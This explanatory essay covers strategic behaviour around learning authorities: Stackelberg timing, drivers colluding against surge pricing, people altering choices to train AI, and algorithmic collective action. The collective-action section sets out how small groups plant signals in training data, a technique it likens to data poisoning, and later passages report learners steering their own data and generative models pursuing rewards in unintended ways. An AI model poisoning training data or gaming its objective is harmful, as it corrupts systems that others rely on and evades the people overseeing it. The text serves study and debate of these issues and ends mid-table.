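Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side moves once, and then the faster side makes a fixed number of updates. They call an authority "proactive" if it is the slower side and "reactive" if it is the faster one.

If an email provider keeps the same spam filter for many months, spammers have time to find the wording that gets the most clicks under it. The provider is then the leader and has to judge each filter by how well it works against spam written to beat it.

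Now suppose the provider retrains its filter every couple of hours, while spammers rewrite their messages once a week. A wording that gets past Monday morning's filter may stop working by Monday evening. The spammers are now the leaders. Nearly all of the week's clicks depend on how the filter responds to the new wording, so they should choose the wording that will do best after that response.

Let μ be the population's behaviour, θ the authority's rule and R(μ, θ) the population's loss. If the authority adapts slowly, the population treats θ as fixed and chooses μ to minimise R(μ, θ). If the authority adapts quickly, the population chooses μ to minimise R(μ, θ(μ)), where θ(μ) is the rule the authority will adopt in response to μ.

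By the theorem, a proactive authority's average loss approaches the lowest it can achieve as the leader of a Stackelberg game. If the authority is reactive, both sides' average losses approach those of the game in which the population leads. The faster side must get close to its best response in every epoch, and the population must be a no-regret learner. A reactive authority can keep refitting its rule, but a proactive one has to experiment by making a small random change to its rule in each epoch and recording its loss once people have responded. For this search to succeed, the authority's loss must be convex in the rule when people's responses are taken into account. The search can also be slow, because the guaranteed bound on average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of epochs. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many epochs.

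A side that moves slowly leads only if it also compares its options by their results. The tax office in the first section changed its rate only once a year, but it never compared rates this way, so it settled at the stable rate instead of the one a leader would choose. Spammers who always write for the current filter give up their lead in the same way.

The theorem also treats the population as a single player. One spammer among thousands barely affects the filter and has little reason to consider how it will respond, even if spammers as a group would benefit from doing so.

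### When both sides prefer the population to lead

Zrnic and colleagues found common prediction problems in which both the authority and the population do better if the population leads. In one of them, an authority predicts an outcome by multiplying a person's score by a weight. Suppose the scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the right weight would be 1 if nobody gamed the rule. Everyone wants a high prediction and can freely inflate their score by up to 2 points.

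If the authority leads, people inflate their scores by the full 2 points, since the weight will not change in response. The authority's best weight is then 0.2. Each person gains 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the authority's loss (half the average squared error) is 0.4 more than the unavoidable loss from chance.

If the population leads, it inflates scores by only 1 point. The authority responds with a weight of 0.5, so each person gains 0.5 and the authority's excess loss is only 0.25. People don't inflate scores by 2 points because the authority would then cut the weight to 0.2, and their gain would fall to 0.4.

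This example depends on a rule with no constant term. If the authority could subtract a fixed amount from every prediction, it could cancel the inflation completely, as the welfare office could when every household hid the same number of sheep.

Zrnic and colleagues studied a logistic regression model in which only unqualified people respond, and only by gaming. They proved that neither side does worse when the population leads, whatever the original data. This result does not depend on everyone inflating their score equally. However, the population's loss in this model counts only the unqualified people's gains from gaming, so the result does not show that qualified people benefit.

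They then simulated 100 people over 50,000 epochs, with 200 updates by the faster side in each. When unqualified people could shift their feature by up to 2 units and 10% or 50% of people were qualified, both sides did clearly better with the population leading. If 90% were qualified, or the limit was 1 unit, the order made no difference in the long run. In a second set of simulations, gaming took increasing effort instead of having a fixed limit. Both sides again did better when the population led, but the advantage shrank as gaming required more effort.

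The simulated people were learning algorithms, and 50,000 weekly epochs would take more than 900 years. But the preference for a leading population usually appeared earlier in the runs.

### Drivers who logged off together

Zrnic and colleagues use ride-hailing drivers as their real-world example of a population that leads. When customers outnumber available drivers, the platform's algorithm adds a surge fee to the fare. Mohlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, used interviews and forum posts to study how Uber drivers regain control from such algorithms. The University of Warwick, where one of the researchers worked, quotes a driver's post from the study: "Guys stay logged off until surge."

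WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a local television report from 2019, described drivers at a Washington airport who raised fares several times a night by turning off their apps together. Between 120 and 150 of them waited in a car park for the evening rush. One driver said that they all turned off their apps five minutes before a plane landed and came back once the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*). Uber replied that the practice was not widespread and that it had safeguards against it, while Lyft warned that drivers could lose their accounts.

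*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) models the incentive to log off as a game between two drivers. Suppose 1.5 customers want a ride on average, and the fare is $10 if both drivers are online, $14 if one logs off and $22 if both do.

- If both stay online, each has a 75% chance of a customer and earns $7.50 on average.
- If only one logs off, the other is certain to get a $14 fare. The one who logged off comes back to a 50% chance of the same fare, worth $7.
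- If both log off and then return, each has a 75% chance of a $22 fare, worth $16.50.

With these numbers, a driver gains by logging off only if the other does too, so the drivers need to coordinate. If there are enough customers, each driver gains by logging off regardless of what the other does. If higher fares drive many customers away, logging off becomes riskier.

Schröder and colleagues also collected about 28 million fare estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At the Washington airport, evening surges came and went with no apparent link to the number of seats on arriving planes. The researchers found similar patterns in cities including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago. They could not see how many drivers were online, so the fares alone do not prove that drivers caused those surges.

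The drivers acted as leaders when they stayed offline and waited for the algorithm to raise the fare. But they profited only because they could then accept customers before the fare dropped. If the algorithm had responded instantly, the surge would have ended as soon as they returned. The drivers did anticipate the algorithm's response, but the case doesn't fully fit the theorem, in which the leader's choice stays in place while the follower adapts.

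### When the two sides move at similar speeds

If neither side adapts much faster than the other, each has to act again before it sees the other's full response. *Deep mechanism design*, an article on using machine learning to design economic policies, warns that learning can then become unstable, because the policy always fits people's past behavior. It compares this to two pedestrians who collide because both step the same way to avoid each other.

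The tax office with a stable inspection rate of 40% can have this problem. When it inspects at rate θ, the share of false returns is 1 − 1.5θ. Suppose the office sets its rate each year to last year's false share, while taxpayers respond to last year's inspection rate. If it starts with 50% inspections and 40% false returns, its inspection rates in every second year are 50%, 25%, 62.5%, 6.25% and 90.6%. The swings die out if either side moves only halfway towards its target each year. They also die out if both sides do, so equal speeds are not always unstable.

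*Deep mechanism design* describes a remedy to use when training a policy in simulation. Simulated people adapt quickly to a fixed policy in an inner loop, while a slower outer loop adjusts the policy. This restores the gap in speed and makes the policymaker the leader.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with people that show what can happen between the extremes. Participants tried to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible by moving a mouse. The circle's size was the participant's cost, and it depended on both the mouse position and an action that an AI adjusted to reduce its own cost. Each version of the game had 30 participants, who faced five AI speeds in 25-second trials.

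When the AI adapted slowly, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium. As it adapted faster, they moved towards the position a Stackelberg leader would choose, and their costs fell while the AI's stayed about the same. Nobody had told them to lead, and they could see only their current cost, so they discovered by trial and error which positions worked well once the AI had responded.

In another version, the screen also showed the cost of nearby positions, calculated as if the AI's action would stay the same. This moved people back towards the Nash equilibrium. The extra information made them worse leaders, probably because it directed them to the best response to the AI's current action.

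In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had found the same effect of machine speed in an experiment with 20 people. They note that the effect would not have occurred if people had adjusted their actions by gradient descent, as the machine did, because changing the speed of gradient descent does not change where it can settle. Both experiments involved hand movements over a few seconds, which are very different from taxpayers' decisions about what to declare.

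### Releasing every update or saving them up

An authority can keep learning from each new record without immediately changing the rule it applies. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules. Under "greedy deploy", the method mentioned earlier, the authority releases a slightly changed rule after every record. Under "lazy deploy", it makes many adjustments before releasing the result. Lazy deploy also converges to the stable rule if ρ is below 1.

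Releasing every update works well when people respond weakly, since the data hardly change between versions. When people respond strongly, each release changes the data the authority is learning from, which slows progress. Holding updates back and releasing them together avoids this, because all the records between two releases come from people responding to the same rule.

Lazy deploy needs more data than greedy deploy but fewer releases. To reduce the squared distance from the stable rule by a factor of 100, greedy deploy needs about 100 times as many records and 100 times as many releases. Lazy deploy needs about 1,000 times as many records but only about 10 times as many releases, if the number of records between releases grows with the square of the number of releases so far.

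Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested both schedules on the simulated loan applicants from the earlier retraining experiment. Greedy deploy did better when applicants could hardly change their features (ε = 0.001). With ε at 100, far beyond the range where either method has a guarantee, lazy deploy did much better, and longer gaps between releases improved it further.

Neither schedule changes who leads, because people in this model respond fully as soon as the authority releases a rule. The authority cannot adapt faster than they do, however often it updates its rules.

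### Why an authority may want to bind itself

An authority can also lose the lead by reconsidering its policy too freely. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People who know this build the houses, and the government then pays for the protection. It would have done better if it had banned the houses or could have committed to not protecting them.

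Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that was best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Patents are another example. The promise of a patent encourages invention, but once the invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises in these examples even though the government is well informed, looks ahead and makes the best choice at every step, because people act on what they expect it to choose later.

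Kydland and Prescott also simulated a loop much like retraining. A government set an investment tax credit using an estimate of how firms behaved. Firms adapted to the policy, economists re-estimated their behaviour, and the government revised the credit. The process usually settled, but in every such case they found a simple rule that did better, typically by a substantial amount. In one example, the first two revisions helped, but later ones made matters worse, and the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the swings grew with every revision.

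This is consistent with the finding that an authority may prefer to follow. An authority that leads can always choose the stable rule, so it can do at least as well as it would under that rule. But it may do better by following if the population has a reason to hold back. People who inflate a score hold back because too much inflation makes the score worthless to them. People building on the flood plain have no such reason, because more houses only strengthen the case for a dam.

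### Quick correction and rules people can rely on

Kydland and Prescott suggest that legislatures adopt simple economic rules, so that any departure is obvious. They also suggest that changes to the rules take effect only after two years. Delay also discourages people from acting against their immediate interests to influence future rules. Someone who values a dollar next month at 90 cents today values $100 in two years at about $8. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) shows that an authority that responds late enough can treat people who look ahead almost as if they cared only about the present.

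But a two-year delay also applies to corrections. If a welfare formula wrongly excludes families who rent their homes, they would wait two years for a fix. Kydland and Prescott allow faster changes in emergencies, which would help those families. People can sometimes create the emergency themselves, though, as the householders on the flood plain do. An exception is safer for errors that nobody could profit from causing, such as a software fault.

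An authority can also announce in advance how it will respond to new information. A tax office might publish a rule that it will double inspections in any trade where more than a tenth of returns turn out to be false. Inspections could then change quickly while the rule stayed the same. But surge pricing also works this way, and the drivers exploited it because they could predict how the fare would respond.

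A fixed way of responding can also give the authority more power over people. In another experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine responded immediately to each person's action using a formula that it adjusted only between trials, by comparing its own results. People responded about as well as they could to each formula, but over successive trials they moved towards the outcome that was best for the machine, and their own results got worse.

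## People who act to change what the AI learns

A taxpayer who hides income because the tax office inspects few returns is responding to this year's rule. Another might declare everything this year, hoping that a clean record will lead to fewer inspections later. The second taxpayer is trying to influence a future rule, so they have to think about what the authority will infer from the data, and may accept a worse result now to change that inference.

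Ordinary records rarely show whether a person is responding to an AI's current rule or trying to influence a future one. The ride-hailing drivers who logged off together exploited a pricing formula without changing it, and the job applicants who described themselves as analytical were guessing what an AI already rewarded. To isolate the wish to influence a future rule, an experimenter has to keep current rewards the same and vary only whether an AI will learn from people's choices.

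### Bargaining with an AI in training

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

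In five experiments, the researchers told some responders that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. These responders changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU.

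*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports two experiments. Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half of them from an AI and half from other people. In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, where bonuses would be three times as high. Another 103 people heard nothing about training. Those who knew about the training rejected more offers of $3 or less. The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was about 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 or more.

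Those 110 people might have been training the AI to make them better offers later. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who trained an AI that only other participants would meet. They rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.7 standard deviations. The 127 people who expected to meet the AI themselves also rejected more than the control group, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the difference between the two training groups was not statistically significant. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, also describes similar results from a version in which nobody in the study would ever meet the AI.

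In the 2024 experiments, people who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers more often when they played again, even though they knew that no AI would learn from them this time. People may therefore not return to their original behaviour when an authority stops collecting training data.

Participants in the 2023 experiments sacrificed very little. The researchers paid out one round at random, at 5% of its value, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost at most 15 cents. The training groups, but not the control group, saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder that an AI would learn from their choices, so some of the effect could come from feeling watched. The researchers also did not ask people why they rejected offers. Kool told WashU that participants may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for the future.

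A later set of experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports his caution. The AI was learning to respond to offers instead of making them. Some participants knew that they would later make proposals to the AI they had trained. Their most profitable strategy was to accept every offer, which would earn them money now and teach the AI to accept their low offers later. They rejected unfair offers anyway. People in these experiments seem to have taught the AI their sense of fairness even when doing so was less profitable.

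Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, then tested what people need to know before they change their behaviour. Most participants agreed to let an AI learn from their choices, but most skipped the explanation of how it would use them. Those who skipped it behaved like people who had never heard about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation had about the same effect as a short one. People who choose to read the explanation may differ from those who don't, so reading it may not be the whole cause. Either way, an authority that discloses its training will collect data both from people who are trying to teach it something and from people who are not.

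### Holding back to avoid a harder rule

People who consider how their results will be used have a reason to hide what they can do. If a factory beats its production target and the planners respond by raising next year's target, the manager will learn to produce less. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The planners' records then understate what the factory can do, because the manager knows how the planners use them.

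The same reasoning can make people hold back from gaming. Suppose a trader can gain 10 this year by exploiting a loophole. The tax office will notice the pattern and tighten the trader's rule, at a cost to the trader of 4 in every later year. If δ (delta) is the value today of a payment of 1 next year, the later losses are worth

4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ/(1 − δ)

The trader does better by not using the loophole when the later losses are worth more than 10, which happens when δ is above 10/14, or about 0.71. The later losses are worth 36 at a δ of 0.9, but only 4 at 0.5. A trader who plans to retire next year has no later losses and will use the loophole whatever the value of δ.

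This restraint keeps the office from learning that the rule can be gamed. It sees no gaming in its records, so it may conclude that the rule is sound and extend it to traders who care less about the future.

When the office learns one rule from everybody, a trader has almost no incentive to hold back, like one spammer among thousands. If N similar traders share a rule, each one's return has only 1/N as much influence on it, so a trader's own gaming costs that trader 36/N instead of 36. Using the loophole gains a trader 10, so holding back still pays with three traders, when gaming costs 12, but not with four, when it costs 9. With a million traders, the cost is 0.000036. They all use the loophole, the office tightens the rule for all of them, and each gains 10 and loses 36.

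Personalised rules restore the incentive to hold back. Suppose the office bases 30% of a trader's treatment on that trader's own record and the other 70% on everyone's. By gaming, the trader then loses 30% of 36, or 10.8, which is just enough to make holding back worthwhile. A detailed shared rule can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If the rule has a separate weight for beekeepers in each district, and only three beekeepers live in one district, those three determine that district's weight.

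### How small groups change a shared rule

People who share a rule with millions of others can regain influence by acting together. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied how large such a group has to be. They describe their model as a reversal of strategic classification, because here people anticipate how the firm will learn. A share α of the population agrees on a way to alter its data, and the firm trains a classifier on both the altered and unaltered records.

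The group may aim to plant a signal, so that the classifier gives a chosen label to anyone whose record contains it. For example, freelancers might want a hiring platform to tag them as skilled in a certain field whenever their résumés contain an unusual character. If members can change both their résumés and the résumés' labels in the training data, they all add the character and the desired tag.

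This works because the group only has to outnumber the other people whose records carry the signal. Suppose the platform has 100,000 résumés and the character would normally appear in 0.1% of them. If 1% of freelancers join, the training data will contain 1,000 résumés with the character and the tag, against about 99 outsiders' résumés with the character. A classifier that fits these data well will give the tag to any résumé with the character.

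The general result allows the signal to take different forms in different records. If the firm finds the best classifier for its data, the chance that the signal works for a random person is at least

1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α

where ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary records that already carry the signal. The number Δ measures how far the desired label trails the most common label among those records, and is at most 1. With ξ at 0.1% and Δ at 1, a group of about 1% is enough for a 90% success rate. If the signal already appears in 5% of ordinary records, the same guarantee requires a third of the population.

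Changing a label is often difficult or impossible, so the group can instead ask only members who already have the desired label to add the signal. If at least 10% of people with any given set of features have that label, and the signal appears in 0.1% of ordinary records, a group of 9% is enough to reach the same success rate.

A group can also try to erase a signal, so that the classifier makes the same prediction whether or not it sees a certain piece of information, such as a sensitive personal detail. When the firm's loss is convex, a group can make the firm adopt any rule the group chooses, as long as that rule is nearly as good as the firm's best rule on ordinary data.

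Hardt and colleagues tested planted signals on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each résumé with up to ten computing skills. They trained the model more than 2,000 times, with groups of different sizes planting the signal. The signal worked almost perfectly with fewer than 100 altered résumés, a fraction of one percent, when members could change both the résumé and its label, and with a few hundred when they could change only the résumé. The signal's position in the résumé hardly mattered, as long as the signal was unique.

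Better training made the model easier to influence, because a well-trained model picks up rare patterns more reliably. Replacing some of the labels with random ones weakened the competing patterns, so a smaller group could influence the model. The researchers conclude that groups have particular power over data with many weak signals, which very detailed records tend to have.

By comparison, a rule that uses no details about individuals is hard for a small group to move. If the tax office inspects returns at random and finds 40% of them false, a typical 5% of taxpayers who all file honestly for a year can lower that figure only to 38%. Replacing random inspection with a model that uses hundreds of features may help the office target cheats better, but it gives small groups many more ways to influence the office.

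The experiments altered stored records, so they did not test whether real freelancers would join such a group or follow its instructions. Members also have a reason to leave the work to others, since anyone who learns the signal can use it later without helping to plant it. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) connects this to the free-rider problem described by the economist Mancur Olson. Mistakes reduce a group's influence too, and *Sync or Sink* (2025) extends the theory to groups that coordinate imperfectly. In the simplest case, if half the members forget the signal, the group has the influence of one half its size.

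Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested pairs of groups on a language classifier and a recommendation system. In some cases, a group that succeeded almost 100% of the time when acting alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when a second group was active. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out that real movements are usually split into several groups. They give bounds on success that a group can calculate even if it knows only part of what the others are doing.

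People can also influence an AI by refusing to supply data. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) note in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* that people who create works used for training can limit access to them, make different works or stop making any. Taxpayers and welfare applicants have much less room to withhold data, because the authority requires it.

### Exploiting a learner over time

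A large company or a coordinated group can also influence an authority by choosing when to behave well. The no-regret methods that find stable mixtures of rules do not necessarily protect the authority from this.

Suppose a tax office chooses each month how to treat one company's refund claims. It can pay them at once, review them or carry out a full inspection. The table gives made-up payoffs for months when the claims are honest and months when they are false.

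| Office's choice | Office, honest claims | Office, false claims | Company, honest claims | Company, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant refund | 1 | −9 | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Full inspection | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The office starts with instant refunds, and each month it picks the option that would have earned the most over all past months. The company files honest claims for 50 months and false ones for the next 50. The office keeps paying instantly for the first six months of false claims, because the gains from the 50 honest months still outweigh the losses. It then switches to ordinary review, which the false claims pass. Full inspection did so badly in the honest months that its total does not catch up within the 100 months. The company earns 3 a month on average.

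A company that had to commit to a fixed share of false claims (a Stackelberg leader) could earn at most 2.2. It would file false claims 10% of the time, the most the office would tolerate before giving up instant refunds. The company earns more than this by changing its behaviour over time.

The office's regret is nevertheless very low. The office scores −4 over the 100 months, while the best single option in hindsight scores 0, because no single option would have suited both halves of the record.

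Many no-regret methods share this weakness. They are "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose an option whose average past payoff is clearly worse than another's. In some games where such a learner has three or more options, the other player can earn more than a Stackelberg leader would, but this can't happen when the learner has only two.

A stricter standard removes the advantage. For each option it has used, the office can ask whether another option would have done better in those same months. In the example, it used ordinary review in 44 months, all of which had false claims, and full inspection would have earned 44 points in those months. No-swap-regret learning, which keeps this kind of regret low, limits the other player to what a Stackelberg leader could earn. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) study a harder version, in which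 the payoffs also depend on something only the learner knows. They ask how much the other player can be sure of earning against any no-regret method.

### Learning late as a defence

Another defence is the delay described in the previous section, which makes people respond almost as if they cared only about the present. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, which counts tax audits among its examples, shows why. If nothing a person does can affect the rule for D rounds, and at most 1 unit is at stake in each round, misleading the authority can bring no more than

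δᴰ + δᴰ⁺¹ + … = δᴰ/(1 − δ)

in today's value.

The more patient people are, the longer the delay must be. If δ is 0.5 per round, a delay of five rounds brings the possible gain below 0.1, but if δ is 0.9, it takes 44 rounds. An office that updates its rule once a year can't wait 44 years, so the guarantee is of little use against patient taxpayers.

Delay makes people's behaviour more informative but doesn't improve it. For the trader with the loophole, at a δ of 0.8, the later losses are worth 16, so the trader holds back. If the office waits three more years before acting on what it sees, the losses are worth only about 8, and the trader uses the loophole. The office now has accurate evidence of the problem but must tolerate three extra years of gaming before it responds.

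A delay would probably do little to change the behaviour in the ultimatum experiments. People who gave up money to train an AI they would never meet had no later profit for a delay to postpone.

### Manipulation or legitimate voice

The techniques for planting a signal closely resemble data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to make a model fail. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the technical overlap but call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". In their view, the firm and the people who supply its data want different things, and those people may legitimately use their data to pursue their own interests. They have in mind gig workers, whose pay and hours depend on algorithms they cannot negotiate with. They also mention social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the originals, so that the platform's algorithm won't promote them.

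People with worse aims can use similar methods. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. If fewer than 100 altered résumés can teach a model to reward a secret character, a fraud ring can use this method as easily as a union can.

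That low threshold also weakens the comparison with voting. A group's influence in an election grows with its numbers, but a group that plants a signal needs a rare signal and good organisation more than members. It also does not have to tell anyone else what it has done. When jobs or benefits are limited, people outside the group may lose places to members who are no better qualified. Defenders can reply that the alternative is not a fair vote either, since the authority usually chooses the data and the objective without asking the people it judges.

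The case for letting people influence what the AI learns is strongest when they supply true information that the rule has ignored. Suppose a welfare formula overlooks rent, and a group of tenants agree to attach their rent receipts to every application. A rule retrained to use the receipts will assess other tenants more accurately too. Adding a secret character to applications has no such benefit, because the character is unrelated to need. The welfare office could tell the two apart by checking whether the new pattern also predicts need among people outside the campaign.

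Even with that check, an authority would have to decide what to do with the choices of the people who trained the AI to be fair. Their rejections did not reflect how they would normally have played, so a model trained on them would predict ordinary bargaining less accurately. But the rejections may have accurately shown how participants wanted an AI to treat people. An authority that needs both kinds of information could ask people directly how it should treat them, and keep those answers separate from the data it uses to predict behaviour.

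## How the authority changes the people it predicts, and who bears the cost

An authority can reduce its prediction errors by learning more about people or by making them easier to predict. For example, an employment office might predict who will find work within a year and use the prediction to decide how much help to give. If half of a group of jobseekers would find work with ordinary help, and the office can't tell which half, its best prediction for each of them is 50%, with an average squared loss of 0.25. With intensive help, 80% would find work, and a prediction of 80% would have a loss of 0.16. With no help, only 10% would find work, and a prediction of 10% would have a loss of 0.09, so an office that tried only to minimize its error would give them no help.

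### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two ways of reducing error by splitting the performative risk of a new rule, θ, into two parts. If R(φ, θ) is the loss of rule θ on the data that people produce under the current rule, φ, then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The first term is the new rule's loss on people as they are now, and an authority reduces it by learning. The term in brackets is the change in loss once people respond, and an authority reduces it by steering. When the employment office switches from ordinary help and a prediction of 50% to no help and a prediction of 10%, the first term is 0.41, compared with a loss of 0.25 under the old rule. Steering then lowers the loss by 0.32, to 0.09.

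Retraining minimises only the first term, so an office that retrains would go on predicting 50%. To gain from steering, it would have to compare how rules perform after people have responded to them, using experiments or a model of the response. An authority that experiments in order to lead, as in the section on speed, can therefore also steer. The coin's optimal rule in the section on stable rules also involved steering, but steering can't harm a coin.

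An authority can also make predictions and then push people towards them. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a fictitious platform that wants to sell an insurer predictions of how much drivers will use its app while driving. The platform gives the insurer predictions for a sample of drivers, then adjusts its notifications for a week to move each driver's app use towards the prediction. Drivers with a high predicted risk get more notifications and become more dangerous. The insurer sees accurate predictions and buys the product, but the predictions may be less accurate for drivers whose behavior the platform doesn't try to change.

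Shmueli and Tafti give no evidence that any platform does this. They point out that it could happen by mistake, if engineers set a system that learns by trial and error to minimise the gap between predictions and behaviour.

### How much an authority can change people

Performative power measures the most that an authority could change a population. Hardt and colleagues define it as

P = the largest average distance between z(u) and z_f(u), over all actions f open to the authority

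where z(u) is person u's data now and z_f(u) is what that person's data would be if the authority took action f. Whoever does the measuring chooses which people, data and actions to count.

The first tax office inspects 40% of returns and finds 40% of them false. The share of false returns would fall to 10% if it inspected every return and rise to 60% if it inspected none. The larger change is the fall of 30 percentage points, so the office's power over false returns is 0.3. Sensitivity, by contrast, measures how much the data change for a given change in the rule.

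Hardt and colleagues proved that an authority with little power can gain little from steering. The loss of a rule fitted to existing data exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most 4LP, where P is the authority's power and L is the most the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. An authority with no power can therefore do no better than fit its rule to existing data. Great power, however, may bring little gain in accuracy. The tax office could change almost a third of all returns, but its optimal rate reduced its loss by only about 0.001.

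In a model of people who change their data to win acceptance, the authority's power depends on people's alternatives. If a licence is worth $500 to an applicant and the next best option is worth $300, the applicant will spend at most $200 to qualify. A single threshold makes only some applicants spend that much, but an authority that sets a separate threshold for each person can make everyone spend it. Personalisation therefore increases the authority's power. Good alternatives reduce it, and when two firms offer the same service and people can freely choose between them, each firm's power falls to zero in equilibrium. Competition cannot protect taxpayers in this way, because they cannot choose another tax office.

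The definition uses the action with the largest effect, so an experiment with any one action gives a lower bound on power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 experiment in which a browser extension randomly rearranged search results. Consistently moving the top result down could change its traffic by as much as 66%. They combine this result with assumed figures to estimate Google's power over a shopping comparison site. They assume that 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and that 70% of those visits happen while the site is one of the top two results. They also assume that the effect is a fifth smaller in second place and, to be cautious, use that smaller effect for both places. Google could then influence about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 66%, or 30%, of the site's traffic from search engines.

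Such estimates assume that people do not affect one another. That assumption is reasonable for clicks on search results over a short period, but taxpayers hear about their neighbours' inspections. A trial on a few hundred taxpayers could therefore give a wrong estimate of what would happen if the office changed its rule for everyone.

### Learners that shift their own data

A learning system can start to steer what it predicts even if nobody designed it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to find out when this happens. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one number increases the learner's average error in that round but makes the other number easier to predict in the next.

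Ordinary training, which only corrects the latest errors, almost never led learners to exploit this. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the survivors often made the bad guess, because it had made their later predictions more accurate by the time they were compared.

Besides this kind of selection, mistakes in assigning credit can be a cause. In a second test, one choice always earned half a point more in the current round but lowered the next round's score by a full point. A learner rewarded only for the current round should always take the extra half point. A common method called Q-learning failed to do so in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it credited the current choice with points that the previous one had earned.

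Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing people an article increased their interest in its topic. Selection among learners made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and faster. The researchers tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment so that none benefited from changes it had caused. This largely solved the problem in the two small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

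A government could create the same kind of selection without advanced AI. Suppose a ministry ranks its regional tax offices by prediction error each year and tells the worst to copy the best. The worst offices will then tend to copy rules that happen to make taxpayers more predictable, even if every office only fits its rule to last year's returns.

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Martin showed in 2023 that commercial incentives and the influence of predictions can together favour false alarms. Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that feedback from the world can lead generative models to pursue a reward in unintended ways and cause harm to others that accuracy tests do not detect.

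### What survives when an authority only retrains

Hardt's July 2026 paper is more reassuring about authorities that retrain without comparing rules by their later results. It shows that the part of the data that predictions do not affect can eventually determine the relative sizes of a rule's weights. For example, if a click depends 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds.

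The same mathematics applies to language models trained partly on their own output. If a tenth of the training data in each round is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the first model's errors also shrink to a tenth of their original size in 22 rounds. If the developer keeps all the old data as well, the same reduction takes billions of rounds.

The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Its result about rankings also assumes that predictions influence everyone equally. Suppose a bank lends in two towns and charges higher interest where it expects more defaults. If it expected no defaults, 10% of borrowers would default in the first town and 8% in the second. Each percentage point of predicted defaults adds 0.5 points to the actual default rate in the first town but 0.8 in the second, where people have smaller savings. As the bank retrains its model, the predictions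 settle at 20% for the first town and 40% for the second. The second town had safer borrowers to begin with, but it ends up with the higher interest rate because high rates cause more defaults there.

### What qualified people pay to be recognised

Gaming can also burden people who have no need to deceive anyone. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines social burden as the average cost a qualified person would have to bear to be accepted, whether or not they choose to bear it.

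Suppose 400 people apply for a licence worth $250 to each of them. Coaching costs $10 for each point it adds to a test score but does not make anyone more competent, so applicants will buy up to 25 points.

| Score without coaching | Applicants | Of whom qualified | Pass mark of 50 | Pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 10 | rejected | rejected |
| 40 | 100 | 30 | pay $100, accepted | rejected |
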